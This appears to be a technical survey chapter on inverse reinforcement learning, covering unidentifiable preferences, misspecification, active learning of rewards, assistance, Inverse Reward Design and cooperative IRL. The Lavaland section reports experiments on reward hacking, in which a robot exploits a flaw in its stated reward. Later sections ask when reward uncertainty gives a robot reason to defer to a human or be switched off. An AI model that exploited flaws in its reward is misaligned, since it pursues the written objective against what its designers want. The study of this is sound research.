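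Additional environments don't help, since an agent that minimizes −R behaves the same way in all of them as one that maximizes R. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy a robot adopts to serve this person, some reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. If rewards in the two rooms range from −1 to 1, the worst loss is 18, from choosing a room worth −9 over one worth 9. Tossing a coin limits the loss to 9, and no policy can guarantee less.

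In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

and has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior over planners. Ordinary Bayesian IRL gives all the probability to the Boltzmann planner with a positive β, so its posterior hides this ignorance completely.

Suppose a wider model allows β to be either 2/9 or −2/9, where the negative value describes someone who tends to choose the worse option. The reward (1, 0) with the positive β and the reward (0, 1) with the negative β both predict trips to A 88% of the time. If the observer considers the two values of β equally probable, the two rewards stay equally probable however many trips are observed. If the observer is 99% sure that β is positive, the probability of (1, 0) rises towards 0.99 as trips to A accumulate, but no higher. The observer therefore infers the direction of the preference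 by assuming that people usually choose what they prefer, an assumption that does not come from the data.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying a planner to a reward gives the policy, and this takes very little extra code. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
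2. Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes, and its planner simply takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. Negating both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.
4. A pair that people would find sensible has to be considerably more complex than the policy, because it contains many detailed judgements about which actions were mistakes.

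The first three steps are close to proofs, given a reasonable programming language, but the fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of these buyers must include the size of the bias for each product and the reason it was larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

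The fourth step matters if the observer turns simplicity into probabilities, which is normally done by halving the prior probability for each additional bit of program length. A difference of ten bits hardly matters in complexity theory, but here it amounts to odds of about 1,000 to 1. If a sensible pair needs thousands of additional bits to describe human biases, this prior practically rules it out in favour of an absurd one. If the fourth step is wrong, sensible pairs can be about as probable as absurd ones, but the third step still leaves the observer with no principled reason to prefer a pair to its opposite. Either one might be a few bits shorter, depending on the programming language.

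### Objections and replies

Someone could design a programming language in which the right answer is very short, but only if they already knew the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language, and require only that operations such as negation and finding a maximum be short.

Another suggestion is to count running time as well as length, which seems to penalize the planner that looks up π once for every possible action. The planner that ignores its reward avoids this penalty because it runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't work either, because each absurd pair has nearly all its complexity in one of the two. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude these pairs, but other absurd pairs could split their complexity equally.

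People infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think this shows that people share "normative assumptions" that go beyond simplicity, so a machine could use the same assumptions if someone could write them down. Owain Evans and colleagues have already worked in this direction by inferring preferences together with particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Another project started from a Boltzmann-like planner and let it adapt to the data. Both depend on which planners the researchers consider plausible.

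The observer might also examine how the demonstrator makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may be calling because she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, the observer could use its code to check whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would need to know what the variables stand for, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

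Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would help in practice, but only because the observer assumes that she understands the game and acts on what she knows. The theorem therefore shows that some assumptions about people have to come from outside the observed behaviour. It doesn't show that learning preferences is impossible, since a fairly weak assumption can rule out the most absurd alternatives.

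### Confidence in the wrong reward

Assuming a fixed model of the demonstrator avoids the problem of unknown planners, but the model may be false. Suppose someone prefers room B but wrongly believes it is locked, so they go to A ten times. With the three candidate rewards used earlier, the posterior probability of (1, 0) is 0.997, the same as for someone who makes those trips because they prefer A. Each further trip to A raises it. The posterior measures uncertainty about the reward on the assumption that the model is right, so its width does not show whether the model is wrong. A robot with this posterior would also have little reason to ask which room the person prefers.

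In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which false assumptions are harmless. They imagine a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward under which its assumed model reproduces the observed policy exactly. The learner may need a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, or one that ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Harmless errors if only the optimal policies matter | Harmless errors if the ranking of all policies matters |
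|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any pattern of mistakes in which the best actions are still the likeliest | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann model is therefore much more robust than the optimality model, but this advantage is smaller if the learner needs the complete ranking of options. Suppose there are three rooms with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and a person chooses the best room 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the best room, but concludes that the other two are equally good. If someone locks the best room, the learner has no reason to prefer the room worth 0.9 to the one worth 0.

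A wrong β is harmless here because doubling β only halves the inferred rewards. The experiments in which overestimating β did damage don't contradict this, because those learners had limited data and priors that fixed the scale of the rewards. The theorem also doesn't cover a person whose β varies from state to state, such as a driver who is careful on motorways but careless in car parks. Such a person's best actions are still the most likely, but the inferred ranking may be wrong.

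### A discount factor that is nearly right

Under all three models, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can lead to the wrong reward being inferred. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even values close to the truth do not guarantee a reward close to the truth, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in their 2022 paper.

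A distance between rewards is useful if a small distance means that optimising one reward instead of the other does little harm. Ordinary distance between lists of rewards doesn't guarantee this, because a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. A better measure first removes the effects of shaping and redistribution, then scales both rewards to the same length. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. Any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to an inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which is an angle of 60 degrees between the scaled rewards.

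Shaping explains why. In the two rooms with rewards (1, 0), let Φ be 100 in room B. The shaped reward gives 90 for entering B and −10 for each further step there. At γ = 0.9, B is worth 0 and A is worth 9, as before. At γ = 0.89, B is worth 9.1 and A is worth 8.1. If the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.9, the observer sees trips to A and accepts the shaped reward as an explanation, even though that reward makes B the better choice at the demonstrator's actual discount factor.

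Checking how well the reward predicts behaviour may not reveal the error, because Cao and colleagues' formula gives rewards that reproduce the observed policy perfectly for any discount factor. Estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so errors much larger than 0.01 in the discount factor are likely.

But these are worst cases, and a sensible prior would give little probability to an entry bonus of 90. Restricting rewards to states rules out the bonus altogether, since A is then better than B in this world at every discount factor if a is larger than b. But restrictions don't remove all errors. Suppose b is 0.8a, the person discounts at 0.95, and the observer assumes 0.9. A person who acts optimally chooses A when the corridor to it has four extra steps and B when it has five. The observer concludes that b lies between 0.59a and 0.66a, a narrow range well below the true value.

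Skalse and Abate also prove that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. With β = 2/9, rewards of (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) send the person to A 50.5% and 49.5% of the time, so a systematic error of one percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. The posterior reflects error that comes only from having seen few trips, because both rewards remain probable, but not bias in how the trips were recorded. The loss from the reversal is small here because the rooms are almost equally good, but the distance measure does not reflect this because it rescales the rewards.

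### Demonstrators who teach

People who know that someone is learning from them behave differently. A cook who is showing a beginner how to prepare chicken may wash their hands slowly and in plain view. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model such a teacher as someone who picks the path j from which an ordinary Bayesian observer would best infer the reward:

P(j | R) ∝ P(R | j)^α

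The posterior on the right is the one from Bayesian IRL, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest paths.

In their first experiment, 59 online participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, some routes made the destination clear earlier than others. Participants who were teaching took the clearer routes on 1.82 of every 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

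In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. Teachers took detours over safe tiles and sometimes went back and forth across them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other participants. A Boltzmann model treats such detours as mistakes, but a standard maximum-likelihood IRL algorithm still recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers than from the others.

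The algorithm's model of the demonstrator was wrong, but the result was still better because the detours contained information that efficient routes left out. However, Ho and colleagues had ruled out positive rewards for coloured tiles. Without that restriction, the algorithm might have inferred that someone who keeps stepping on an orange tile enjoys it. So whether teaching helps an observer who expects ordinary behaviour depends on which rewards the observer allows.

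### Learning from many tasks

Watching a person in several environments may remove ambiguity that remains after watching them in one. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person whose own reward θ, which covers things like safety and courtesy, stays the same across tasks. Each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking a car, and the person behaves optimally for the sum of the two.

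If the learner can design the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In every state, the person can stay or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and sees whether the person stays. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, each demonstration halves the remaining range, so seven demonstrations determine every reward to within 0.01. The number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. It doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration covers all of them.

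Usually a learner can't choose its tasks. In the other version, tasks arrive in any order, even the least helpful one, and the learner acts first. If its policy falls short of the best by more than ε, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all the rewards still possible, and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new one around what is left. With d features, the number of mistakes is at most

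2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes any method makes grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). If the person shows single trajectories instead of a complete policy, the upper bound also grows with 1/ε².

The limit on mistakes doesn't mean that the learner finds θ. If the learner gets the same task every day, one demonstration is enough for it to do the task well, and it learns nothing more about θ. Even if the learner can choose the task rewards, it learns nothing in an environment where all policies lead to the same feature totals.

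The guarantees also require that the person never makes mistakes and that the learner knows the person's environment exactly. A single mistake could make the learner permanently discard the true reward. Additional tasks don't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's argument either, although knowing a task's reward helps. If someone goes to room A more often when paid to, an observer who assumes that people like being paid can infer that this person is probably not minimizing their reward.

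### Comparisons and stronger priors

Other kinds of evidence can distinguish between rewards that fit the same demonstrations. In the two-room world, asking someone to compare one step in room A with nothing at all would separate (1, 1) from (0, 0). Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur, provided that the comparisons cover all possible pieces of behaviour, including single steps and empty ones, and that people make mistakes according to the Boltzmann rule with a known β.

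How often people choose the worse of two options reveals how much worse it is, while perfectly consistent answers may reveal little more than an order. For example, someone who always ranks destination A above B and B above C has not said whether they would swap a certain trip to B for an even chance of A or C. What can be inferred therefore depends on exactly how people make mistakes, which is the part the model is most likely to get wrong. Comparisons of complete trajectories from the usual starting point also leave some reward shaping undetected.

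Combining two kinds of evidence reduces the ambiguity only if each rules out rewards that the other allows. Most kinds of evidence from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments may help more.

An observer can adopt a stronger prior without collecting new data. Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a learner that searches only a restricted set of rewards, such as those that are zero in most states. If the true reward is in the set with probability 1 − δ, and the assumed model is robust to the demonstrator's actual behaviour for every reward in the set, the learner finds a reward equivalent to the true one with at least that probability. For example, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one transition has a reward. If the true reward is outside the set, its posterior probability stays at zero however long the observer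 watches.

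## Choosing actions and questions under a posterior over rewards

When a robot has a posterior over rewards, the best action may differ from one possible reward to another. Ramachandran and Amir proved that if the robot aims only to maximize expected reward and will learn nothing more about the reward, it can choose its actions using only the posterior mean.

### Planning for the mean reward

By Ng and Russell's formula, the values of the states under a fixed policy π are (I − γT_π)⁻¹R, where T_π holds the policy's transition probabilities. The matrix depends on the policy but not on the reward, so the value of starting in state s is a weighted sum of the rewards:

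V_π(s, R) = w(s, π)·R

Because the weights are the same for every R, averaging over the posterior gives

E[V_π(s, R)] = w(s, π)·E[R]

The right-hand side is the value of π in an MDP whose reward is the posterior mean. The optimal policy for that MDP maximizes this value in every state, so no other policy has a higher expected value.

Before any demonstration in the two-room world, the rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally probable, and their mean is (2/3, 2/3). The mean is not one of the three candidates, but it still gives the correct expected value for either room, 9 × 2/3 = 6.

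Ramachandran and Amir's statement of the theorem is slightly too strong. They consider how far a policy falls short of the optimal value in each state, and conclude that planning for the mean minimizes the expected p-norm of these shortfalls for every p. The proof works for p = 1, where the norm is a plain sum. With p infinite, the norm is the largest shortfall, and the claim can fail. Suppose two rewards, R₁ and R₂, are equally probable and the robot has to choose an action in each of two unconnected states:

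| | Loss under R₁ | Loss under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First state, action 1 | 10 | 0 |
| First state, action 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Second state, action 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Second state, action 2 | 11 | 0 |

Planning for the mean reward selects action 1 in both states, so the largest shortfall is 10 under both R₁ and R₂. Switching to action 2 in the second state changes the largest shortfall to 11 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, an average of 5.5.

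The theorem holds for ordinary expected reward, so uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make a robot cautious or give it a reason to defer to anyone. Suppose a robot knows that room A has a reward of 0.5 and thinks that room B has a reward of either 10 or −8, with equal probability. The mean for B is 1, so the robot goes to B, as it would if it were certain that B was worth 1.

The mean also depends on how strong the preferences are under each hypothesis. Replacing (0, 1) with (0, 10) would pull the mean heavily towards B, though both rewards describe someone who prefers B. In Bayesian IRL, a known β sets the scale, since someone with rewards (0, 10) would almost never go to A. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, concedes that averaging over utility functions requires this kind of calibration, and suggests that readers who are uneasy about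 it think of utility as money.

### The value of asking

The theorem assumes that the robot won't learn anything more about the reward. If it can ask first, its choice can depend on the answer r, and the expected value of the information is

Σ_r P(r) max_π E[V_π | r] − max_π E[V_π]

The value of asking is never negative, because the robot can ignore the answer. In the two-room world, a complete answer always lets the robot choose a room worth 9. Without it, the robot expects 6, so asking is worth 3. The table shows how this value changes as the robot watches someone go to A.

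| Trips to A observed | Value of acting now | Value of a complete answer | Entropy of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 8.28 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 8.88 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 8.98 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1, the robot should ask after up to two trips, but not after three. By then the entropy has fallen by 60% and the value of asking by more than 99%. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the person prefers A or doesn't care, and going to A is right in both cases.

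The same formula applies to any source of information, including a person who may switch the robot off. Watching one trip before any other demonstration is worth 2.28. After one trip to A, watching one more is worth nothing, because another trip to A would confirm the robot's choice and a trip to B would only make the rooms equally attractive again. Watching two more trips is worth 0.48, because two trips to B would change the decision. If each observation reduces the robot's reward by 0.1, a robot that considers only one observation at a time will stop watching too early.

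### Planning a series of questions

Chajewska, Koller and Parr's elicitation method chose each question by its immediate expected value, and so could stop too early in the same way. Boutilier proposed planning the whole series of questions as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the complete state and acts on its beliefs about it. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. At each step the program either asks a question or makes a decision, which ends the process. If P is the current distribution over utility functions, P_r the distribution after answer r, and c(q) the cost of question q, the Bellman equation becomes

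V(P) = max { max_d EU(d, P), max_q [−c(q) + γ Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r)] }

where EU(d, P) is the expected utility of decision d. The questions are standard gambles, which ask whether the person would prefer a given outcome for certain or a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The model allows for wrong answers.

Boutilier illustrates the advantage with seven outcomes, six of which form a ring. The person values two neighbouring outcomes in the ring at about 0.95 and the other four at about 0.05, but the program doesn't know which two the person prefers. One decision guarantees the seventh outcome, worth about 0.75. Each other decision leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes in the ring with equal probability, and is worth 0.35 on average.

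If the program asks whether the person loves the first outcome and the answer is yes, two pairs remain possible and the best gamble is worth 0.725, still below 0.75. Since no single answer changes the decision, a program that looks one question ahead asks nothing. But two or three accurate answers identify the pair and raise the value to 0.95, before subtracting 0.02 for each question.

Utility functions and gambles vary continuously, so Boutilier's program approximates V with quadratic functions. On a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, training took more than three hours and left an average error of about 2.5%. After training, the program chose each question in a few hundredths of a second. Because of the approximation, it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

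### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

An assistant can also infer what a person wants from their ordinary actions, without interrupting to ask. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2007) studied an assistant that watches a person and helps where it can. The person has one goal from a known list, such as cooking a particular dish. After each of the person's actions, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every goal. Its model of the person starts as the Boltzmann rule and gradually adapts to the individual.

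Each goal is in effect a reward function, so this is Bayesian IRL with a short list of rewards. Solving the resulting POMDP exactly is impractical, so the assistant chooses the action with the lowest expected cost

H(s, a) = Σ_g P(g) Q_g(s, a)

where Q_g(s, a) is the cost of action a for an assistant that knows the goal is g. This differs from planning for the mean reward, because every Q_g assumes that the assistant will know the goal from the next step onwards. When the likely goals call for different help, waiting therefore looks attractive.

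In the two-room world with no demonstrations, the same rule gives waiting one step a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and entering a room a value of 6, so the robot waits. If no information arrives, it waits forever. Fern and colleagues' assistant avoids this because the person keeps acting and revealing the goal.

Twelve people tested the assistant in two computer games. In one, it opened doors for a player collecting wood, food or gold. In the other, it helped prepare one of eight recipes. The tests compared full planning for each goal with a shortcut that assumes the assistant will help only once and then leave the person to finish alone.

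| Game and method | Actions an optimal player would need alone | Actions players took with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, full planning | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Doors, short-cut | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Kitchen, full planning | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| Kitchen, short-cut | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

The comparison with an optimal player probably understates the benefit, since real players also make unnecessary moves when alone. But the experimenters assigned the goals and gave the assistant the complete list, which makes inference much easier than it would be in most homes.

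In the kitchen, the full-planning assistant tended to wait until it was nearly sure of the recipe, while the short-cut assistant acted sooner. Fern and colleagues could not yet explain this difference. Perhaps the full-planning assistant loses little by waiting because it plans to help again later, whereas the short-cut assistant plans as if it can help only once.

Looking several steps ahead raised the saving in simulations of the door game from 54% to as much as 62%, but increased the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. Looking ahead made no significant difference in the kitchen. The simulated players followed exactly the policy that the planner assumed, which real people would not.

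In a longer paper with the same title, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proved that finding the best assistant is as hard as solving POMDPs in general, even when each action has only one possible outcome. They also proved that a simple strategy does well if people accept useful help and can ignore useless help without being set back. In the simplest case, each goal determines the person's next action, and the assistant prepares for the most probable action. If the person does something else, the goals consistent with that action had at most half of the probability. With eight equally likely recipes, the assistant can therefore be wrong at most three times. More generally, the strategy's expected loss compared with an assistant that knows the goal is at most the entropy of the distribution over goals.

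### Choosing which demonstrations to request

A learner that can't be told the reward directly can still choose which states to request demonstrations in. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced this idea as active IRL. Their program requests the demonstrator's action in the state where the demonstrator's action probabilities are most uncertain under the posterior.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with two states to show that the criterion of Lopes and colleagues can waste questions. In the first state, one action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 1. In the second state, each action is independently worth 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 with probability 0.9. With β = 2, the criterion scores the states 1.0 and 0.86, so it selects the first, where the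 best action is already clear. The answer would also reveal almost nothing about whether that action is worth 5 or 7. If these are Q-values, the demonstrator takes it 99.97% of the time if it is worth 5 and 99.999% of the time if it is worth 7.

Brown, Cui and Niekum proposed a criterion in 2018 that accounts for how bad mistakes could be, using value at risk. At the 5% level, this is the loss that the learner has a 5% chance of reaching or exceeding. The learner requests a demonstration in the state from which its current policy has the highest value at risk. Bajgar and colleagues object that the loss may come from a later decision. Suppose a corridor leads at random to one of two junctions, and the learner's choice at each has an independent 4% chance of being badly wrong. The value at risk is zero at each junction, but it is positive in the corridor because the chance that at least one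 choice is wrong is about 8%. The learner would therefore request a demonstration of what to do in the corridor, where there may be nothing to decide.

#### Information gain

An alternative is to maximize the expected information gain, the average amount by which a demonstration reduces the entropy of the posterior. This separates ignorance about the reward from randomness in the demonstrator. In a "jail" that nobody can leave, all actions are equally good and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses at random, so the next action is hard to predict even though seeing it would reveal nothing about the reward.

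A 2023 method by Kweon, Hwang and Park, which requests whole trajectories where it expects unpredictable actions, had this problem. In the tests in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), it requested only demonstrations that began in the jail. Choosing by information gain gave lower entropy and better policies than random selection on 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 grids.

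They also compared whole trajectories, which averaged 8.8 steps, with questions about single states. The learner learned more from one trajectory than from one state, but less than from the same number of states chosen separately. The better request therefore depends on how much of the demonstrator's time each one takes. Someone in a driving simulator can easily drive for another minute, but would find it tedious to label hundreds of unrelated snapshots.

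#### Asking only about what matters

As the two-room table showed, a learner can remain uncertain about the reward long after it knows what to do. Bajgar and colleagues' later method, PAC-EIG, therefore seeks information about the errors in the learner's policy. The aim is a "probably approximately correct" policy, whose expected total reward falls short of the best possible by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For each state and action, the method records whether the action would be no better than the learner's choice, slightly better or substantially better. It then requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about these comparisons.

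The researchers proved that if no policy yet meets the target, some demonstration has at least a certain expected information gain. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the learner must eventually reach the target. With |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of requests is at most

4h |A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

where h is at most log(3) |S||A|(|A| − 1). This is the first such guarantee for active IRL with a demonstrator who makes mistakes, but the bound is extremely loose. For the two rooms, with β = 2/9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, it comes to more than six million. With the three candidate rewards, one trip is enough, since it leaves only an 8% chance that the learner has chosen the wrong room.

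The experiments used 16 random versions of each grid and simulated demonstrators who followed the Boltzmann rule with a known β. On a 10 × 10 grid where every run began in one of two states, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero loss within 50 questions. Unweighted PAC-EIG, Brown and colleagues' criterion, and maximizing information about the reward all did worse. The gap between the two versions of PAC-EIG suggests that the weighting helped by avoiding questions about irrelevant states. On an 8 × 8 grid where runs could start anywhere, Brown and colleagues' criterion roughly matched the information-based methods.

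### Aversion to risk

When the robot can't ask, a designer may want it to be careful, which requires an objective other than expected reward. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst fixed percentage of cases. Bajgar and colleagues used CVaR to derive risk-averse policies from QVIRL's posterior.

Suppose the two-room world has a third room, C, with a reward that the robot knows to be 0.8 per step, for a total of 7.2. After one trip to A, room A is worth 9 with probability 0.92 and 0 with probability 0.08, so its mean of 8.28 is higher than C's value. But in the worst tenth of cases, A is worth 0 about four times out of five and averages 1.85. A robot that maximizes this average, the CVaR at the 10% level, therefore chooses C. After three trips to A, the average over the worst tenth rises to 8.81, and the robot switches to A.

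Plain value at risk would not have shown the danger after one trip. The bad outcome has a probability below 10%, so the result at the edge of the worst tenth is 9.

The mean-reward theorem doesn't apply to CVaR, which depends on how the rewards are spread around the mean. The posterior supplies that spread, but the designer has to decide how much weight to give the worst cases. A designer who considers only the worst 1% of cases will get a more cautious robot from the same evidence.

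### When the stated reward is only evidence

A designer usually writes a robot's reward function, and designers can make mistakes too. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues including Russell, treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In one example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target by dirt paths and avoid grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it properly.

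The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. If w is the true list of feature weights, the probability of writing the weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the list of feature totals that a robot optimizing w̃ would produce in the training environment. This is the Boltzmann rule, with reward functions as the options. If there is no lava in training, weights that differ only in how they score lava have the same likelihood. The posterior for lava is then as wide as the prior, even if the designer wrote down a specific number.

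Bayes' rule also needs the normalizing constant, which depends on w and sums over every reward the designer could have written. Each term requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum in two ways. One uses a random sample of alternative rewards. The other applies maximum entropy IRL as if the robot had seen β demonstrations with the feature totals φ̃.

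The mean-reward theorem implies that this posterior alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves four steps, each with a reward of −1, and the reward weight on lava is 10 or −10 with equal probability. Crossing gains 4 on average, so a robot that plans for the mean crosses. It stays out only if it puts extra emphasis on the bad case, in which crossing loses 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the posterior with risk-averse planning.

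#### The Lavaland experiments

They tested the combination on simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognize lava, but the training maps had given the designer no reason to score it correctly. Another version tested reward hacking, in which a robot exploits a flaw in its stated reward. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. When the sensors disagreed, it preferred a target that both recognized.

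In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator and instead saw 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer scored the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and used examples of these three terrains to fit a linear formula that predicted the score from the numbers. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava, because many other formulas would have worked equally well in training and some of them gave lava a low score.

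All the methods did worse when the designer instead trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of those labels, and it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava square as a target.

The experiments compared the complete method with literal obedience, so they don't separate the effect of the posterior from that of cautious planning. They also used a simulated designer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that real designers may make systematic errors that the model excludes.

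#### Asking the designer

A robot cautious enough to avoid everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. In the shortcut example, the cautious robot always takes the detour and gains nothing. A robot that can ask about lava crosses only when the weight is 10, and gains 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be essential.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea. The designer repeatedly picks the best reward from a small set instead of writing one from scratch. The program chooses each set to maximize the expected information gain about the true reward. As *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains, the program works out how a robot would behave in the training environment under each reward in the set. After the designer chooses, it uses the feature totals from those behaviours to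 update the posterior. A set is useful only if its rewards lead to different behaviour in the training environment, so questions about lava require an environment that contains lava.

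## How the posterior became a reason to defer to humans

A robot that asks its designer about lava uses the designer as a source of information. In most of the methods covered so far, the person has a fixed role, which is to demonstrate, choose or answer as the robot's model assumes. In 2016 Russell and several colleagues at Berkeley recast the problem as a game in which a person and a robot pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The robot can then use its posterior over rewards both to choose actions and to work out whether it would gain by letting the person overrule it.

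### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a simple recipe in which a robot watches a person, infers their reward function, and acts on it. One flaw is easy to fix. A robot that adopts a coffee drinker's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. The robot should instead have the fixed objective of maximizing the person's reward, and use IRL to get information about what that reward is.

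The recipe also assumes that people act efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but people who act this way are poor teachers. For example, someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game that fixes both flaws. It consists of

- a set of states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot,
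- transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions,
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ stands for the human's preferences,
- a prior over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor.

At the start, θ is drawn from the prior, and only the human sees it. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. Both receive the same reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, even though the reward function has no term for either.

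### The robot's belief as part of the state

Cooperative games with private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player must reason about everything the other may have seen. CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. The CIRL paper uses a 2013 result by Nayyar and colleagues to replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both of them see. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the robot and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ.

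The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP in which each hidden state pairs a world state with a value of θ. The two-room world with three candidate rewards has 3 × 3 = 9 hidden states. If the human has two actions, the coordinator also chooses among 2³ = 8 rules at every step, so the problem can still be large.

It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The robot can discard the history of the game, because its posterior contains everything the robot needs from it to act optimally. Since the belief works like part of the state, the human can choose actions to influence it, and the robot can choose actions that will prompt an informative response from the human.

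This describes the best two players could do if they agreed on their policies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real person to follow such an agreement.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

In the paper's main example, the human and the robot both make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

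Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this concludes only that θ is below 0.5, so it plans for the mean, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one item of each kind, worth 1, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's work. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

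Ordinary IRL is thus the robot's best response to a human who ignores it. But when the robot uses IRL, the human can do better by taking the robot into account, so the paper advises designers to expect experienced users to break the assumption that demonstrators simply maximize reward.

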